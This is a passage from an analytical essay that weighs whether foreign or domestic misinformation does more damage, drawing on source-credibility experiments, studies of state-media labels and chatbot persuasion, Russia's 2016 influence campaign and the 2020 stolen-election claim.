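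These doubts support only half of the argument. If people are hard to persuade, foreign propaganda does little damage, but much domestic misinformation does little damage too. Wilde wants policymakers to pay more attention to corruption, unresponsive government and unequal access to power, which can reduce trust even without misinformation.

The third version of the argument comes from the Global South, the mostly poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Ong and Jackson (2026), in *What counter-disinformation funders got wrong*, draw on a project with more than 100 activists, researchers and policy experts. They argue that the counter-disinformation field, led by richer countries, has lost touch with what matters to the people it is supposed to help. The newspaper columnist Francis Angelo (2026), in *Funders keep missing disinformation’s real battleground*, reports that one Brazilian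 participant said work on foreign influence would "probably be 73rd on my list" of priorities.

Angelo identifies specific domestic networks as the greater threat: trolls who work for local politicians in the Philippines, extremists in Brazil around the 2022 election and the ruling party's online operation in India. The column doesn't measure their effects. *Cooperative Dynamics of Censorship, Misinformation, and Influence Operations* (2025) also finds that research in richer countries concentrates on foreign interference, while operations in the Global South often serve states that want to shape opinion at home.

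Ong and Jackson's interviews are good evidence of what practitioners consider urgent, but weaker evidence of how much damage each kind of operation does. Activists see local politicians' trolls every day but may never notice a well-hidden foreign campaign. Better measurements are scarce. In an earlier essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Ong and Jackson cite a review of 155 studies of ways to counter disinformation, more than 80 per cent of them conducted in richer countries.

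### Why foreign states may be more dangerous

Many security officials and researchers think that foreign states are the greater threat because they have more resources, more patience and hostile aims. Axios reports that Russia and China have spent decades building organisations for this work, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, warns that AI is making it far easier for China to produce believable content. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) describes internal documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy about a system of AI personas that builds psychological profiles of its targets. According to one file, it had targeted 117 members of the US Congress.

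The point about aims is the most serious because the harm may take years to appear. A politician who lies to win office usually wants a working state to govern, while a hostile government may be content to paralyse it. Nurcombe (2026), in *War of words*, a report for a British think tank, argues that Russian campaigns prepare for future aggression in Europe by weakening the continent's cohesion. If so, a survey taken just after an election would miss most of the damage.

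States can also steal and leak documents. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, told Hendrix that leaks of hacked material mattered more in 2016 than Russia's social media posts. Leaks can be powerful propaganda, but authentic documents presented accurately aren't misinformation, so they fall outside the comparison. Wilde cites historical research suggesting that foreign interventions, including covertly released scandals, threats and campaign donations, may have changed election results. This research is evidence that interference can work, but it doesn't isolate the effect of false claims.

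Large budgets and hostile plans don't show that an operation succeeded. Axios notes that China has historically struggled to engage audiences abroad. Rid warns that contractors exaggerate their results to win promotions and funding, a reason for caution about GoLaxy's files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence that AI-generated manipulation works in real-world settings.

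### The problem of disguise

The main logical objection is that readers respond to where they think a message comes from, while the conclusion is about where it actually comes from. If a Russian operator convincingly poses as a Texan, readers will give him as much credence and standing as a real one. People's preference for compatriots would then explain why seemingly domestic messages do more damage, but it can't by itself explain why a local message would do more damage than a disguised foreign one.

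Defenders of the argument can reply that faking a nationality is easier than building a reputation. A foreigner posing as a Texan may pass for a neighbour but lacks a senator's following or a local newspaper's record. Foreigners who are exposed may also lose their audience's trust, whereas a domestic liar may still have a party to defend them. How much these replies help depends on how often foreigners' disguises succeed.

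A foreign government can persuade real citizens to spread its claims. Sombatpoonsiri writes that people in Southeast Asia do so for money, for an advantage over domestic rivals, or because they agree with anti-Western messages. She argues that foreign operations would have less influence without these local actors and a receptive public. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, also attributes much of the danger to local conditions, such as low trust and contested political legitimacy.

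This makes it hard to divide the damage between foreign and domestic sources. Suppose the foreign network invented the rumour about the dam, and the party leader picked it up and broadcast it to six million people, persuading 60,000 of them. Both the network and the leader were necessary to persuade those 60,000, so counting them once as foreign damage and again as domestic damage would double the total.

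### What would refute each premise

| Premise | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|
| People give compatriots more credence and standing | Readers who see the same message from a domestic or a foreign source, assigned at random, believe it equally often and think both sources equally entitled to speak |
| Domestic speakers have larger audiences | Records of what people actually saw show that foreign sources reached as many of them |
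| Wider reach and belief bring more harm | Places where a false claim spread widely and convinced many people have no more harmful action or lost trust than similar places it did not reach |
| Domestic misinformation is harder to remove or answer | Platforms, courts and opponents stop or correct domestic claims as quickly and effectively as foreign ones |
| Cheap content favours those who already have an audience | Unknown operators use AI to gain large real followings as easily as established figures expand theirs |

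If people trusted openly foreign sources as much as domestic ones, the claim that domestic misinformation does more damage per message would lose its main support. Domestic misinformation could still do more damage in total because it reaches more people. If false claims rarely led to harm even when widely believed, both the per-message claim and the claim about total damage would be harder to defend.

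Some findings count against individual premises of this argument. *Cooperative Dynamics* cites research in which images often influenced people more than the credibility of the source. The Social Science Research Council's *The Global Majority Has its Own Counter-Disinformation Agenda* (2025) reports that Brazil's electoral court acted decisively against disinformation in the 2022 elections. So some states can restrain domestic speakers, though activists elsewhere fear giving their governments that power.

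Domestic propagandists with large audiences do not always get the election result they want. In Thailand's 2023 election, influencers and media outlets that supported the establishment accused the opposition party Move Forward of taking money from the CIA. As Sombatpoonsiri notes, the party still won the largest share of the vote, although nobody knows how much larger that share would have been without the accusation.

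## Whether people discount a message because it is foreign

The Thai influencers who accused Move Forward of taking CIA money assumed that voters would hold a foreign connection against it. The argument about domestic misinformation has a similar first premise, that people give more credence and standing to sources from their own political community. Researchers can test this by showing everyone the same message and changing only the named source. Their experiments suggest that people avoid foreign outlets but often accept what those outlets say, and that a foreign connection harms a speaker's standing more reliably than it reduces belief in the message.

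### The same article from different outlets

*The Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* (Peterson and Allamong, 2022) reports five experiments in two surveys of 6,042 and 5,068 Americans. Respondents first chose which of several outlets they wanted to read. Regardless of their choice, they were then randomly assigned to read an article credited to a well-known outlet, the same article credited to a little-known outlet, or no article.

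Three of the experiments compared a large, well-known newspaper from the respondent's state with an unknown local outlet, which was either a partisan website or an invented newspaper with a plausible name. The other two compared *USA Today* with RT, which the Russian government funds.

The table gives each article's effect on opinion in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the exact middle of public opinion past about 4 per cent of the population.

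| Article | Well-known outlet | Unknown outlet | Effect of well-known outlet | Effect of unknown outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of state taxes | State newspaper | Partisan local website | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Criticism of state taxes, repeated | State newspaper | Partisan local website | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Correction of false election-fraud claims | State newspaper | Invented local newspaper | 0.09 | 0.09 |
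| Partisan division in the US | *USA Today* | RT | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Threat of cyberattacks | *USA Today* | RT | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All five combined | – | – | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The well-known outlet had a clear advantage only in the first tax experiment, and that advantage disappeared when Peterson and Allamong repeated the experiment. The article on partisan division had no statistically significant effect under either name, so the cyberattack article is the better evidence about RT.

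The outlets differed much more in whether people wanted to read them. Respondents picked the well-known outlets 38 per cent of the time and the unknown ones 14 per cent. Only 3 per cent picked RT. Yet among people who had not picked RT, its articles shifted opinions by 0.06 and 0.07 standard deviations, about as much as among respondents overall.

If people read only what they choose, a rough estimate of an outlet's average influence is the share of people who choose it multiplied by its effect on them. That gives 0.042 for the well-known outlets (0.38 × 0.11) and 0.014 for the unknown ones (0.14 × 0.10). The well-known outlets have three times the influence, almost entirely because more people choose them. This gives more support to the premise that domestic speakers have larger audiences than to the premise that people trust them more.

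The experiments are weaker evidence about whether people discount foreign messages, because many readers may not have known that RT was Russian. The outlet dropped the name Russia Today in 2009. Three-quarters of respondents across the five experiments could recall their article's outlet, but someone can remember the letters "RT" without connecting them to Russia. In a 2020 experiment, only about four in ten people who saw an RT video without a label knew that a government funded the channel.

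The results are also consistent with a moderate difference. For the cyberattack article, the 95 per cent interval for *USA Today*'s advantage runs from −0.04 to 0.07. RT's effect was 0.07, so *USA Today* could have been anything from less persuasive than RT to twice as persuasive.

Peterson and Allamong attribute the similar effects partly to a decline in trust in established media. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of Americans who considered *USA Today* believable fell from 72 per cent in 1986 to 48 per cent in 2012. Respondents also trusted unknown outlets nearly as much as familiar ones, rating them 0.44 and 0.51 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. A domestic outlet with a stronger reputation might have a larger effect.

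### State-media labels

Social media companies have tried to make foreign sources easier to recognise. YouTube began labelling state-funded channels in 2018, and Facebook and Twitter, now called X, introduced labels for state media in 2020. Experiments on whether these labels reduce belief seem to have conflicting results.

In the 2020 experiment described in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, Nassetta and Gross showed 1,275 Americans either a birdwatching video or an RT video claiming that elite media were inventing stories about Russian interference in that year's election. People who saw the RT video without a label trusted mainstream news about 5 per cent less than the birdwatching group did. The drop was smaller with YouTube's own label, a line below the video stating that the Russian government funded RT. The researchers detected no drop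 when they displayed the same words within the video frame for ten seconds before and after the clip.

*Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation* (Arnold and colleagues, 2021) tested a more alarming notice on 1,483 Americans shortly before the 2020 election. Democrats saw a meme accusing Republicans of suppressing votes, and Republicans saw one accusing Democrats of voter fraud. Some versions had a conspicuous warning symbol and a statement that the account belonged to the Russian government or to an unnamed foreign government.

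Among Twitter users, the Russian notice made Democrats 23 per cent less likely to call the claim true and Republicans 8 per cent less likely. The notice about an unnamed government reduced belief by 26 per cent among Democrats and 17 per cent among Republicans. Democrats on Facebook responded only when the notice named Russia, and Republicans on Facebook did not respond measurably to either notice. Participants saw the platform they preferred, so the differences between platforms may reflect who uses each one.

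Twitter's own labels had much less effect. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* reports an experiment with 2,555 Americans in May 2022 that copied Twitter's small grey text under the account name. The tags identified the account as state-affiliated media from China, Serbia or an unnamed country. None measurably changed how accurate people thought false tweets were or how much they trusted the outlet. A fact-check label reduced belief in the tweets.

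| Experiment | Label | Share who noticed or recalled it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nassetta and Gross | YouTube's label below the video | 51% | Smaller drop in trust in mainstream news |
| Nassetta and Gross | Same words within the video frame | 71% | No detectable drop |
| Arnold and colleagues | Warning symbol naming a Russian or foreign government | – | Less belief, except among Republicans on Facebook |
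| *State media tagging* | Twitter's small grey tag | 15–31% | No measurable change in belief |
| *State media tagging* | Blue fact-check label below the tweet | 52% | Belief down from 1.92 to 1.73 on a scale of 1 to 4 |

Whether people notice the label explains much of the disagreement. Most people in the 2022 experiment missed Twitter's tag, although 84 per cent could identify a tweet they had seen. YouTube changed its label from grey to blue between Nassetta and Gross's two experiments, and the share of people shown the label who knew that RT was state-funded rose from 36 to 51 per cent.

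But visibility may not explain everything. Suppose a label affects only the people who remember it. The fact-check label reduced average belief by 0.193 points and 52.1 per cent of people remembered it, which implies a reduction of about 0.37 points among those people (0.193 / 0.521). If the state-media tags had worked equally well on everyone who remembered them, they would have reduced average belief by these amounts:

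| Tag | Share who recalled it | Expected reduction | Largest reduction within the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 14.6% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Unnamed country | 25.2% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Serbia | 31.3% | 0.12 | 0.03 |

In each case, the data rule out a reduction as large as expected. This check is rough, since a label can influence people who later forget it, but it suggests that the tags had little effect even on readers who saw them. A state-media tag identifies who is behind an account but, unlike a fact-check, does not mark a claim as false. A third of respondents said they had at least moderate trust in state-affiliated media. Among those who trusted it most, the tag may even have increased belief in false tweets.

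Arnold's notice gave readers a stronger reason for doubt. It was attached to posts under false names, so readers learned both that the source was foreign and that someone had tried to hide this. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two facts. A similar notice exposing a domestic party's fake account might have reduced belief just as much.

Readers also distinguish between foreign countries. *State media tagging* cites an experiment by Tao and Horiuchi, who found that tags for state media from authoritarian countries did not change perceived accuracy, while tags for state media from democracies increased it. A foreign source can therefore make a message seem more accurate.

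### Labels in everyday use

Evidence from the platforms is mixed. *Look who's watching* (2021) compared engagement with state-funded YouTube channels before and after YouTube labelled them as such. The only significant change was that RT's videos received fewer likes. *State media tagging* cites a study by Liang and colleagues which suggests that Twitter users shared Chinese state media less after the tags appeared.

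Twitter removed all its state-media labels in April 2023, six months after Elon Musk bought the company. It had just applied one to National Public Radio, an American broadcaster. Views of state-media posts and engagement with them seem to have increased afterwards, but a post can get more attention without becoming more believable.

X later introduced a feature that shows where accounts are located. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) examined accounts whose real location differed from the one they had presented. These accounts posted less after the feature arrived, but average engagement per original post did not detectably change. The feature seems to have affected the people who ran the accounts more than their readers. However, many of the accounts may have been running scams rather than political campaigns, and readers who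 never checked the location could not have reacted to it.

### Experiments that name the country

Labels are easy to miss, so a better test would make sure people know which country a message comes from. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) did this with a chatbot in April 2026 in *The persuasive power of large language models*. They told some Americans that they would talk to DiscoveryAI, a new American model, and others that they would talk to ZhengheAI, a new Chinese one. Both were actually GPT-4o. Over three rounds of conversation, the chatbot argued against each person's view on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

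The final sample of 403 people excluded anyone who could not recall the model's name and country. Before the conversation, participants rated the Chinese model somewhat lower on benevolence and integrity, but not on competence. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position by about 10 points out of 100 on average, from 25.4 to 35.8. Despite their initial suspicion of the Chinese model, the model's country made no detectable difference to the size of this shift, or to how often participants conceded a point or argued back.

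This is the most direct test of perceived origin, but it can rule out only a large effect. Liu and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of at least 0.28 standard deviations, or about 5 points. The Chinese label could therefore have reduced the chatbot's 10-point effect by a third without the experiment reliably detecting it. The evidence was also weaker for the surveillance topic than for the non-political one.

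The setting may have favoured the foreign source too. The label named a technology company and did not mention the Chinese government, and neither topic was a dispute between China and the United States. People may judge an argument about social media on its merits but become suspicious if a Chinese chatbot defends China's claim to Taiwan. They may also care less about who supplies an AI system than about who employs a human speaker. Labels identifying AI as the author made little difference in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues.

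A smaller study did find a preference for compatriots. In *Tackling online disinformation at the institutional and societal level*, Gaufman and Schoonvelde (2025) took six posts by known disinformation accounts on the Russian network VKontakte and presented them as posts on X by invented people with AI-generated faces and Dutch, German, Romanian or other names. They asked 152 university students to rate the posts' credibility from 1 to 5.

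Students gave slightly higher ratings to authors who shared their nationality and gender, but the content mattered more, and few students mentioned the author's identity when explaining their answers. Gaufman and Schoonvelde conclude that domestic actors may be a more credible threat than foreign ones, and argue that European policy focuses too much on foreign actors. Their result gives this some support, but 152 students are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The experiment also compared ordinary strangers, so it can't show what happens when the foreign source is a government or the domestic one is a well-known politician.

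People can also prefer foreign sources to domestic ones. *Internationalized Propaganda* describes an experiment in China in which strong nationalists trusted domestic propaganda that appealed to their national pride, while weak nationalists trusted foreign sources that were usually critical of the government. Both groups found foreign-sourced propaganda more credible when it came from a country friendly to the Chinese government. People who distrust their own government may regard a foreign source as more independent, which would give foreign propagandists an advantage with them.

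### Receptive readers in Germany

A survey of 2,303 German voters provides some evidence on who those readers are. Mader, Marinov and Schoen (2022) ran eight experiments in the survey for *Foreign Anti-Mainstream Propaganda and Democratic Publics*. On a range of foreign and domestic issues, respondents read either the Kremlin's version, which attacked mainstream politics, or the usual Western one. The researchers randomly varied whether they named the source.

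The Kremlin's messages influenced people who distrusted the government, believed in conspiracy theories or paid little attention to politics, but they had little effect on anyone else. Even in these groups, the effects were small. Naming the Russian source made only a modest difference and was not generally an effective defence.

The audience matters when comparing the damage done by foreign and domestic propaganda. Most of the general public may ignore a Russian message whether or not they know its origin, but learning that it is Russian may not put off members of a Telegram channel for people who already think the government lies. An average across the whole population would miss this difference.

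### A trusted domestic name

People may still be more inclined to believe a domestic institution with a strong reputation. Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with the BBC, which is far more dominant in Britain than any one outlet is in the United States. In a 2020 survey, 62 per cent of people who followed the news named the BBC as the source they would turn to for accurate coverage, and no other outlet exceeded 9 per cent.

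The researchers showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users a realistic picture of a message about climate change or voter identification. The message was either true or false, and it either had a BBC News logo and link or named no source. One false message, for example, claimed that the Sun's natural cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century. Participants rated how credible the message was from 0 to 4:

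| | BBC News named | No source named |
|---|---|---|
| True message | 2.01 | 1.84 |
| False message | 1.89 | 1.65 |
| Both together | 1.95 | 1.75 |

The BBC's name raised credibility ratings by about 0.2 points overall. Participants rated a false message with the BBC's name about as credible as a true one without it (1.89 and 1.84). When they saw the BBC's name, they were also less likely to ask the sender for more information, which could leave a false claim unchallenged in a family chat.

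The effect was small, accounting for less than 1 per cent of the variation in credibility ratings. The BBC was compared only with no source at all, so the result can't show whether people trusted it because it was British or because it had a good reputation. A respected foreign broadcaster might have raised credibility just as much. The BBC is also an awkward example for the argument about domestic misinformation, because anyone, including a foreign operator, can copy its logo to lend credibility to false messages it did not publish.

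### Foreign help and the right to be heard

Perceived legitimacy has two parts, credibility and standing. The best evidence on standing comes from *Muddying the Waters* (Chow and Levin, 2025), a study of how people react when protesters in their own country receive foreign help.

Researchers surveyed 2,563 Americans and 2,664 Canadians about an imaginary protest in which some 5,000 people were trying to stop an oil pipeline because it ran too close to a community's water supply. One group read that there had been no foreign interference. The others read that their country's intelligence agencies were 75 or 100 per cent certain that Russia, Saudi Arabia or Norway had given the protesters money or training.

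| Change caused by the report of foreign help (percentage points) | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree that the government should give in to the protesters | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| Strongly agree that police should arrest the protesters | +6.8 | +8.4 |

Norwegian help was as damaging as Russian help. It also made no significant difference whether the protesters received money or training, or whether the help began before or after the protests. This suggests that people objected to foreign involvement in general, not only to interference by a hostile state.

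Support for concessions fell partly because respondents doubted the protesters' sincerity. Lower ratings of their commitment accounted for 18 per cent of the drop in the United States and 15 per cent in Canada. One Canadian dismissed the protest as "just a make work project financed by the Saudi government". Criticism was strongest among extreme nationalists and among people who cared most about the environment, who might have been expected to defend the protesters.

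The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of foreignness, because respondents also read that foreign agents hoped to sabotage their country's fossil fuel production to benefit the agents' own companies. Even someone with no general dislike of foreign involvement would have reason to object to that. The accusation also came from intelligence agencies, and it might have persuaded fewer people if it had come from a rival politician.

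Still, the effect matters because the protesters were citizens. They gave the same warning about the water supply in every version and lost support only because of who was said to be helping them. Accusations of foreign ties, like those in Bangladesh and Romania, can therefore hurt domestic speakers if people believe them.

A foreign government's standing with an audience may also depend on the subject. Mader and colleagues expected Germans to accept foreign governments taking part in debates about foreign policy, but not in debates about Germany's internal affairs. They found some evidence that foreign messages were less effective on domestic issues. Germans may therefore be more receptive to a Russian message about NATO than to one about German pensions.

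### The missing comparison

The evidence that a foreign source hurts a message's standing is stronger than the evidence that it makes people less likely to believe the message. A message can lose support when people see that its source is foreign, especially if they also learn that someone concealed the source, but it loses little when they don't notice. But people don't always discount a message they know is foreign. In the chatbot experiment, participants knew which country's model they were talking to and still changed their minds.

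This weakens the claim that domestic misinformation does more damage per message. Domestic speakers' greater standing could still matter a great deal for calls to action. Someone may believe a foreign broadcaster's claim that an election was stolen but join a protest only when their own party's leader calls for one.

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle whether people discount a message because it is foreign. Researchers would take one false political claim and attribute it at random to a domestic or a foreign source that participants know equally well. They would check that participants had noticed the source, then measure whether participants believed the claim, thought the source was entitled to make it, and acted on it. In the dam example, half the participants would hear from the leader of a national party that the foundations had cracked, and the other half would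 hear the same words from an equally famous politician in a neighbouring country.

None of the existing experiments fully tests whether people discount a false message because it is foreign. Peterson and Allamong compared a famous American newspaper with a little-known Russian channel, and Vaccari and colleagues compared the BBC with no source. Liu and colleagues matched their two sources closely, but both were invented companies, and the study did not focus on false claims. Chow and Levin measured reactions to foreign help for domestic protesters, not to a foreign speaker.

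One obstacle to testing whether people discount foreign messages is that the effect of an article can be small. RT's cyberattack article shifted opinion by 0.07 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a foreign source halved an effect of that size, a simple experiment would need about 12,800 people in each group, although accounting for respondents' earlier opinions would reduce the number. Conversations have much larger effects, so experiments on them need far fewer people. With about 700 people in each group, a version of the chatbot experiment could detect whether a foreign source reduced the effect by a quarter. That version could also replace the invented companies with a party and a foreign government that participants already know.

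## Russia's 2016 campaign and the American stolen-election claim of 2020

Real campaigns never offer a direct comparison between a domestic speaker and an equally famous foreign one, but researchers have studied two American cases in unusual detail: Russia's attempt to influence the 2016 presidential election, and the false claim that fraud cost Donald Trump the 2020 election. People wrote the messages in both cases, so AI can't explain why the consequences were so different.

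### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency, a company in Saint Petersburg with close ties to the Kremlin, employed people to pose as Americans on social media. *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) puts its output for 2016 at more than 57,000 posts on Twitter, 2,600 on Instagram and 2,400 on Facebook. At Musser's average of 44 cents for a post written by a person, these 62,000 posts would have cost about $27,000. Many of them had images, so the real figure was probably higher, but writing was not the campaign's main expense.

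The agency often courted people before it tried to influence them. Jamieson (2019), in *How Russian Hackers and Trolls Exploited U.S. Media in 2016*, describes how it invited Christians to "like" a post if they wanted Jesus to beat Hillary Clinton in a boxing match, and later sent them attacks on Clinton and on Muslim women. The agency first showed Black Americans an advertisement with a photograph of Beyoncé's backup dancers, then near election day told the same group, "No one represents Black people. Don't go to vote."

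Much of this was propaganda that contained no checkable factual claims. Some was plain disinformation, such as advertisements telling Clinton's supporters that they could skip the queue by voting from home by text message or tweet. The campaign originated in Russia but appeared American because its accounts had names such as "Being Patriotic" and "Heart of Texas".

### How many people saw the Russian posts

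Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen the agency's content over two years. Writers often give this as the number who did see it, which is much harder to measure.

The best data come from Twitter. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied 1,496 Americans who answered surveys in April and October 2016, reported their votes after the election and let the researchers link their answers to their Twitter accounts. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and searched for those that Twitter had traced to the agency. They could see which posts had appeared in a person's feed but not which ones the person had read.

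About 63 per cent of the panel had at least one Russian post in their feeds during the eight months before the election. Roughly 51 million American adults used Twitter, which suggests that about 32 million of them were potentially exposed (0.63 × 51 million).

That sounds like a lot of people, but most of them received very little. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media. A few people received most of the Russian posts. The table combines the average of 4 posts a day with the concentration that Eady and colleagues measured over the whole eight months:

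| Respondents | Share of all Russian exposures | Implied Russian posts per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed 1% | 70% | 280 |
| Next 9% | 28% | 12 |
| Other 90% | 2% | 0.09, or one every eleven days |

The figure of 280 is very rough because the most exposed 1 per cent were only about fifteen people. The last row is more informative. At the height of the campaign, nine out of ten Twitter users could have gone more than a week without a Russian post in their feeds.

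The comparison with politicians and news media counts all their posts, most of which were presumably accurate. Together they supplied 141 posts a day. If more than about 3 per cent of those were misleading (4 / 141), people saw more misleading posts from prominent domestic sources than Russian posts of any kind. Eady and colleagues did not measure that percentage.

Few people followed the Russian accounts. By election day, 75 to 80 per cent of exposures came from retweets by other users, so Americans were mostly the ones distributing the posts. The posts also went mainly to people who already agreed with them. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

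### Whether the posts changed opinions or votes

Because the panel answered the same questions before and during the campaign, the researchers could test whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their views more. They looked at people's ideology, their positions on eight issues, including the border wall and the proposed ban on Muslim travellers, and how far apart they thought the candidates were. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in these views.

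The study could have missed a small effect. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, the data rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but not effects as large as those in Peterson and Allamong's experiments, where an article shifted opinion by about 0.1 standard deviations.

The result for votes is more precise. Exposure was associated with a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. At first sight, the upper end looks large enough to have mattered in Wisconsin, which Trump won by 0.77 points.

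But the estimate applies only to people who used Twitter, about 21 per cent of adults. If Russian posts moved 0.78 per cent of them from Clinton to Trump, that would be about 0.16 per cent of all voters (0.78 × 0.21). Each switch changes the lead by two votes, so Trump's lead would have grown by about 0.33 points, less than half his margin in Wisconsin. Clinton also needed to win Michigan and Pennsylvania. If voters in these states used Twitter as much as other Americans did, Russian tweets are unlikely to have decided the election.

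Bail and colleagues also found no significant effect on six measures, including dislike of the other party and the range of political accounts people followed. They tracked 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter often, from October to November 2017, and compared those who interacted with the agency's accounts with those who did not. Interactions with the Russian accounts made up about 0.1 per cent of these people's likes, mentions and retweets.

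This is much weaker evidence. Only 44 people interacted with a Russian account for the first time between the two surveys, and a simple comparison of 44 people with 1,106 others can reliably detect only effects of about 0.43 standard deviations or more. The researchers later enlarged the group to 213 by using surveys from 2016 to 2018 and again found no effect, but those surveys had only one suitable question. The researchers also say their data can't show what happened in the 2016 election.

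A working paper cited in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* reports a conflicting result. Twitter users posted at a different rate and in a different tone after the agency's automated accounts contacted them. The working paper describes this as a correlation, and a change in how people tweet does not establish a change in how they vote.

All this evidence concerns Twitter. The agency may have had more influence on Facebook, where far more Americans had accounts. One Facebook post asking people to put veterans' benefits before refugees drew more than 700,000 engagements. Nobody has matched Facebook feeds with users' votes in the same way, so the effect of those posts is unknown.

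### The hacked emails

The strongest objection to these findings is that they concern the wrong part of the Russian campaign. Hackers from Russian military intelligence also stole emails from the Democratic National Committee and from John Podesta, who chaired Clinton's campaign. They released some through invented fronts called DCLeaks and Guccifer 2.0, and then through WikiLeaks, an established publisher of leaked documents. The emails then reached newspapers and television, which had much larger audiences than the fake accounts.

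Jamieson explains how this could have changed votes. News coverage influences which subjects people consider important, and undecided voters give those subjects more weight. A candidate who gets more negative coverage than the other tends to lose support. As the election approached, up to one voter in eight had not chosen a candidate, so the effect did not depend on changing firm opinions.

The events of Friday 7 October 2016 are her best example. At 3 p.m. the US government announced that Russia had directed the theft of emails, and the news led cable television for about half an hour. Shortly after 4 p.m. the *Washington Post* published a recording in which Trump boasted of grabbing women. At 4.32 p.m. WikiLeaks released the first of Podesta's emails. Coverage of the emails then drew attention away from Russia's role in the hacking and gave the press a damaging story about Clinton to set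 against the recording of Trump. Debate moderators later drew on the hacked material for questions.

In an interview with PBS, Jamieson also argued that the emails were no longer identified with Russia by the time they reached the public, because people read them in American newspapers and knew of WikiLeaks as the source. If so, the emails gained credibility from domestic media even though a foreign state had stolen and released them.

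The theft, the order of events and the volume of coverage are well documented, but the leaks' effect on votes is hard to isolate because the same weeks included the Trump recording, two televised debates and a letter from the FBI's director reopening the question of Clinton's own email server. One of Jamieson's examples, a Russian account's tweet about the murdered Democratic staff member Seth Rich, dates from May 2017, too late to have affected the election.

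Sceptics point out that forecasts based on conditions such as the state of the economy predicted the result quite well. *Cyberwar*, a review of Jamieson's book in the New York Journal of Books, estimates that everything in the campaign together moved the popular vote by about a third of a percentage point, which would mean the emails had only a small effect. But Jamieson notes that 78,000 votes in three states, about 0.06 per cent of all the votes cast, would have changed the outcome. Even a tiny effect could therefore have been decisive, though the same is true of the FBI letter and many other events that autumn.

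The emails therefore can't settle how foreign and domestic misinformation compare, because most of them were authentic and they reached the public through American journalists. They are good evidence that a foreign state can have more influence through another country's news media than through thousands of fake accounts.

### The claim of fraud before the 2020 vote

Russia's interference in 2016 may have helped prepare Americans to believe the false claim that the 2020 election was stolen. Eady and colleagues suggest that the interference may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which led many to doubt that Trump had won legitimately. After hearing for four years that one election was illegitimate, people may have found it easier to believe the same of the next. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and the 2016 and 2020 results were mostly doubted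 by different voters.

In 2020 the doubts about the election came mainly from President Trump. Many states expanded postal voting because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and he repeatedly said this would lead to fraud, although researchers and journalists had consistently found such fraud to be rare. Benkler, Tilton and colleagues (*Mail-In Voter Fraud*, 2020) traced the claim through 55,000 online news stories, five million tweets and 75,000 public Facebook posts from March to August.

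Researchers examined whether the stolen-election claim had spread up from social media or down from politicians and the press. If it had started with ordinary users, attention to it should have risen on social media without prompting from powerful people. Instead, news stories, tweets and Facebook posts nearly always peaked together, and most peaks followed something Trump had tweeted, told reporters or said on Fox News. The Republican National Committee and Trump's campaign staff often made the same argument at the same time, which suggests an organised effort.

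Journalists who did not believe the stolen-election claim also helped spread it. They treated whatever a president said as news and favoured dramatic statements. Many also avoided taking sides, so they reported the allegation without calling it false. Benkler and colleagues think this coverage mattered most for people with little interest in politics, who often rely on local stations and the main television networks.

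By September 2020, before most people had voted, 43 per cent of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that fraud was a major problem with postal voting, compared with 11 per cent of Democrats. Among Republicans who got their political news only from Fox News or talk radio, the figure was 61 per cent. This doesn't prove that these outlets persuaded them, since people who already suspected fraud may have preferred them. But these Republicans didn't need social media to encounter the claim, because they could hear the president make it on television.

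### From felt-tip pens to "Stop the Steal"

Once voting began, ordinary people supplied much of the material for the stolen-election claim. Shortly after the polls closed in Arizona, an unknown Twitter user wrote that officials had given Trump voters felt-tip pens and were now rejecting their ballots. Pima County replied from its official account that the pens were fine. Hundreds of thousands of tweets about the pens followed anyway, according to *The 2020 election integrity partnership* (West, 2020). Charlie Kirk, who led the conservative group Turning Point USA, posted three of the tweets that did most to spread the story.

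The Election Integrity Partnership, a group of four American research organisations, monitored such stories as they appeared. According to its report, *The Long Fuse* (2021), some claims came from politicians and influencers, and their followers repeated them. Others started with a voter's honest mistake, which influencers and partisan websites then presented as further evidence of a plot.

This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that politicians and the press were in charge, because the two studies cover different months. Benkler and colleagues stopped collecting data in August. By November, Trump's supporters had been hearing about fraud for months, so a voter who was puzzled by a pen already had an explanation, and the story about pens could support the president's claim without his having to invent it.

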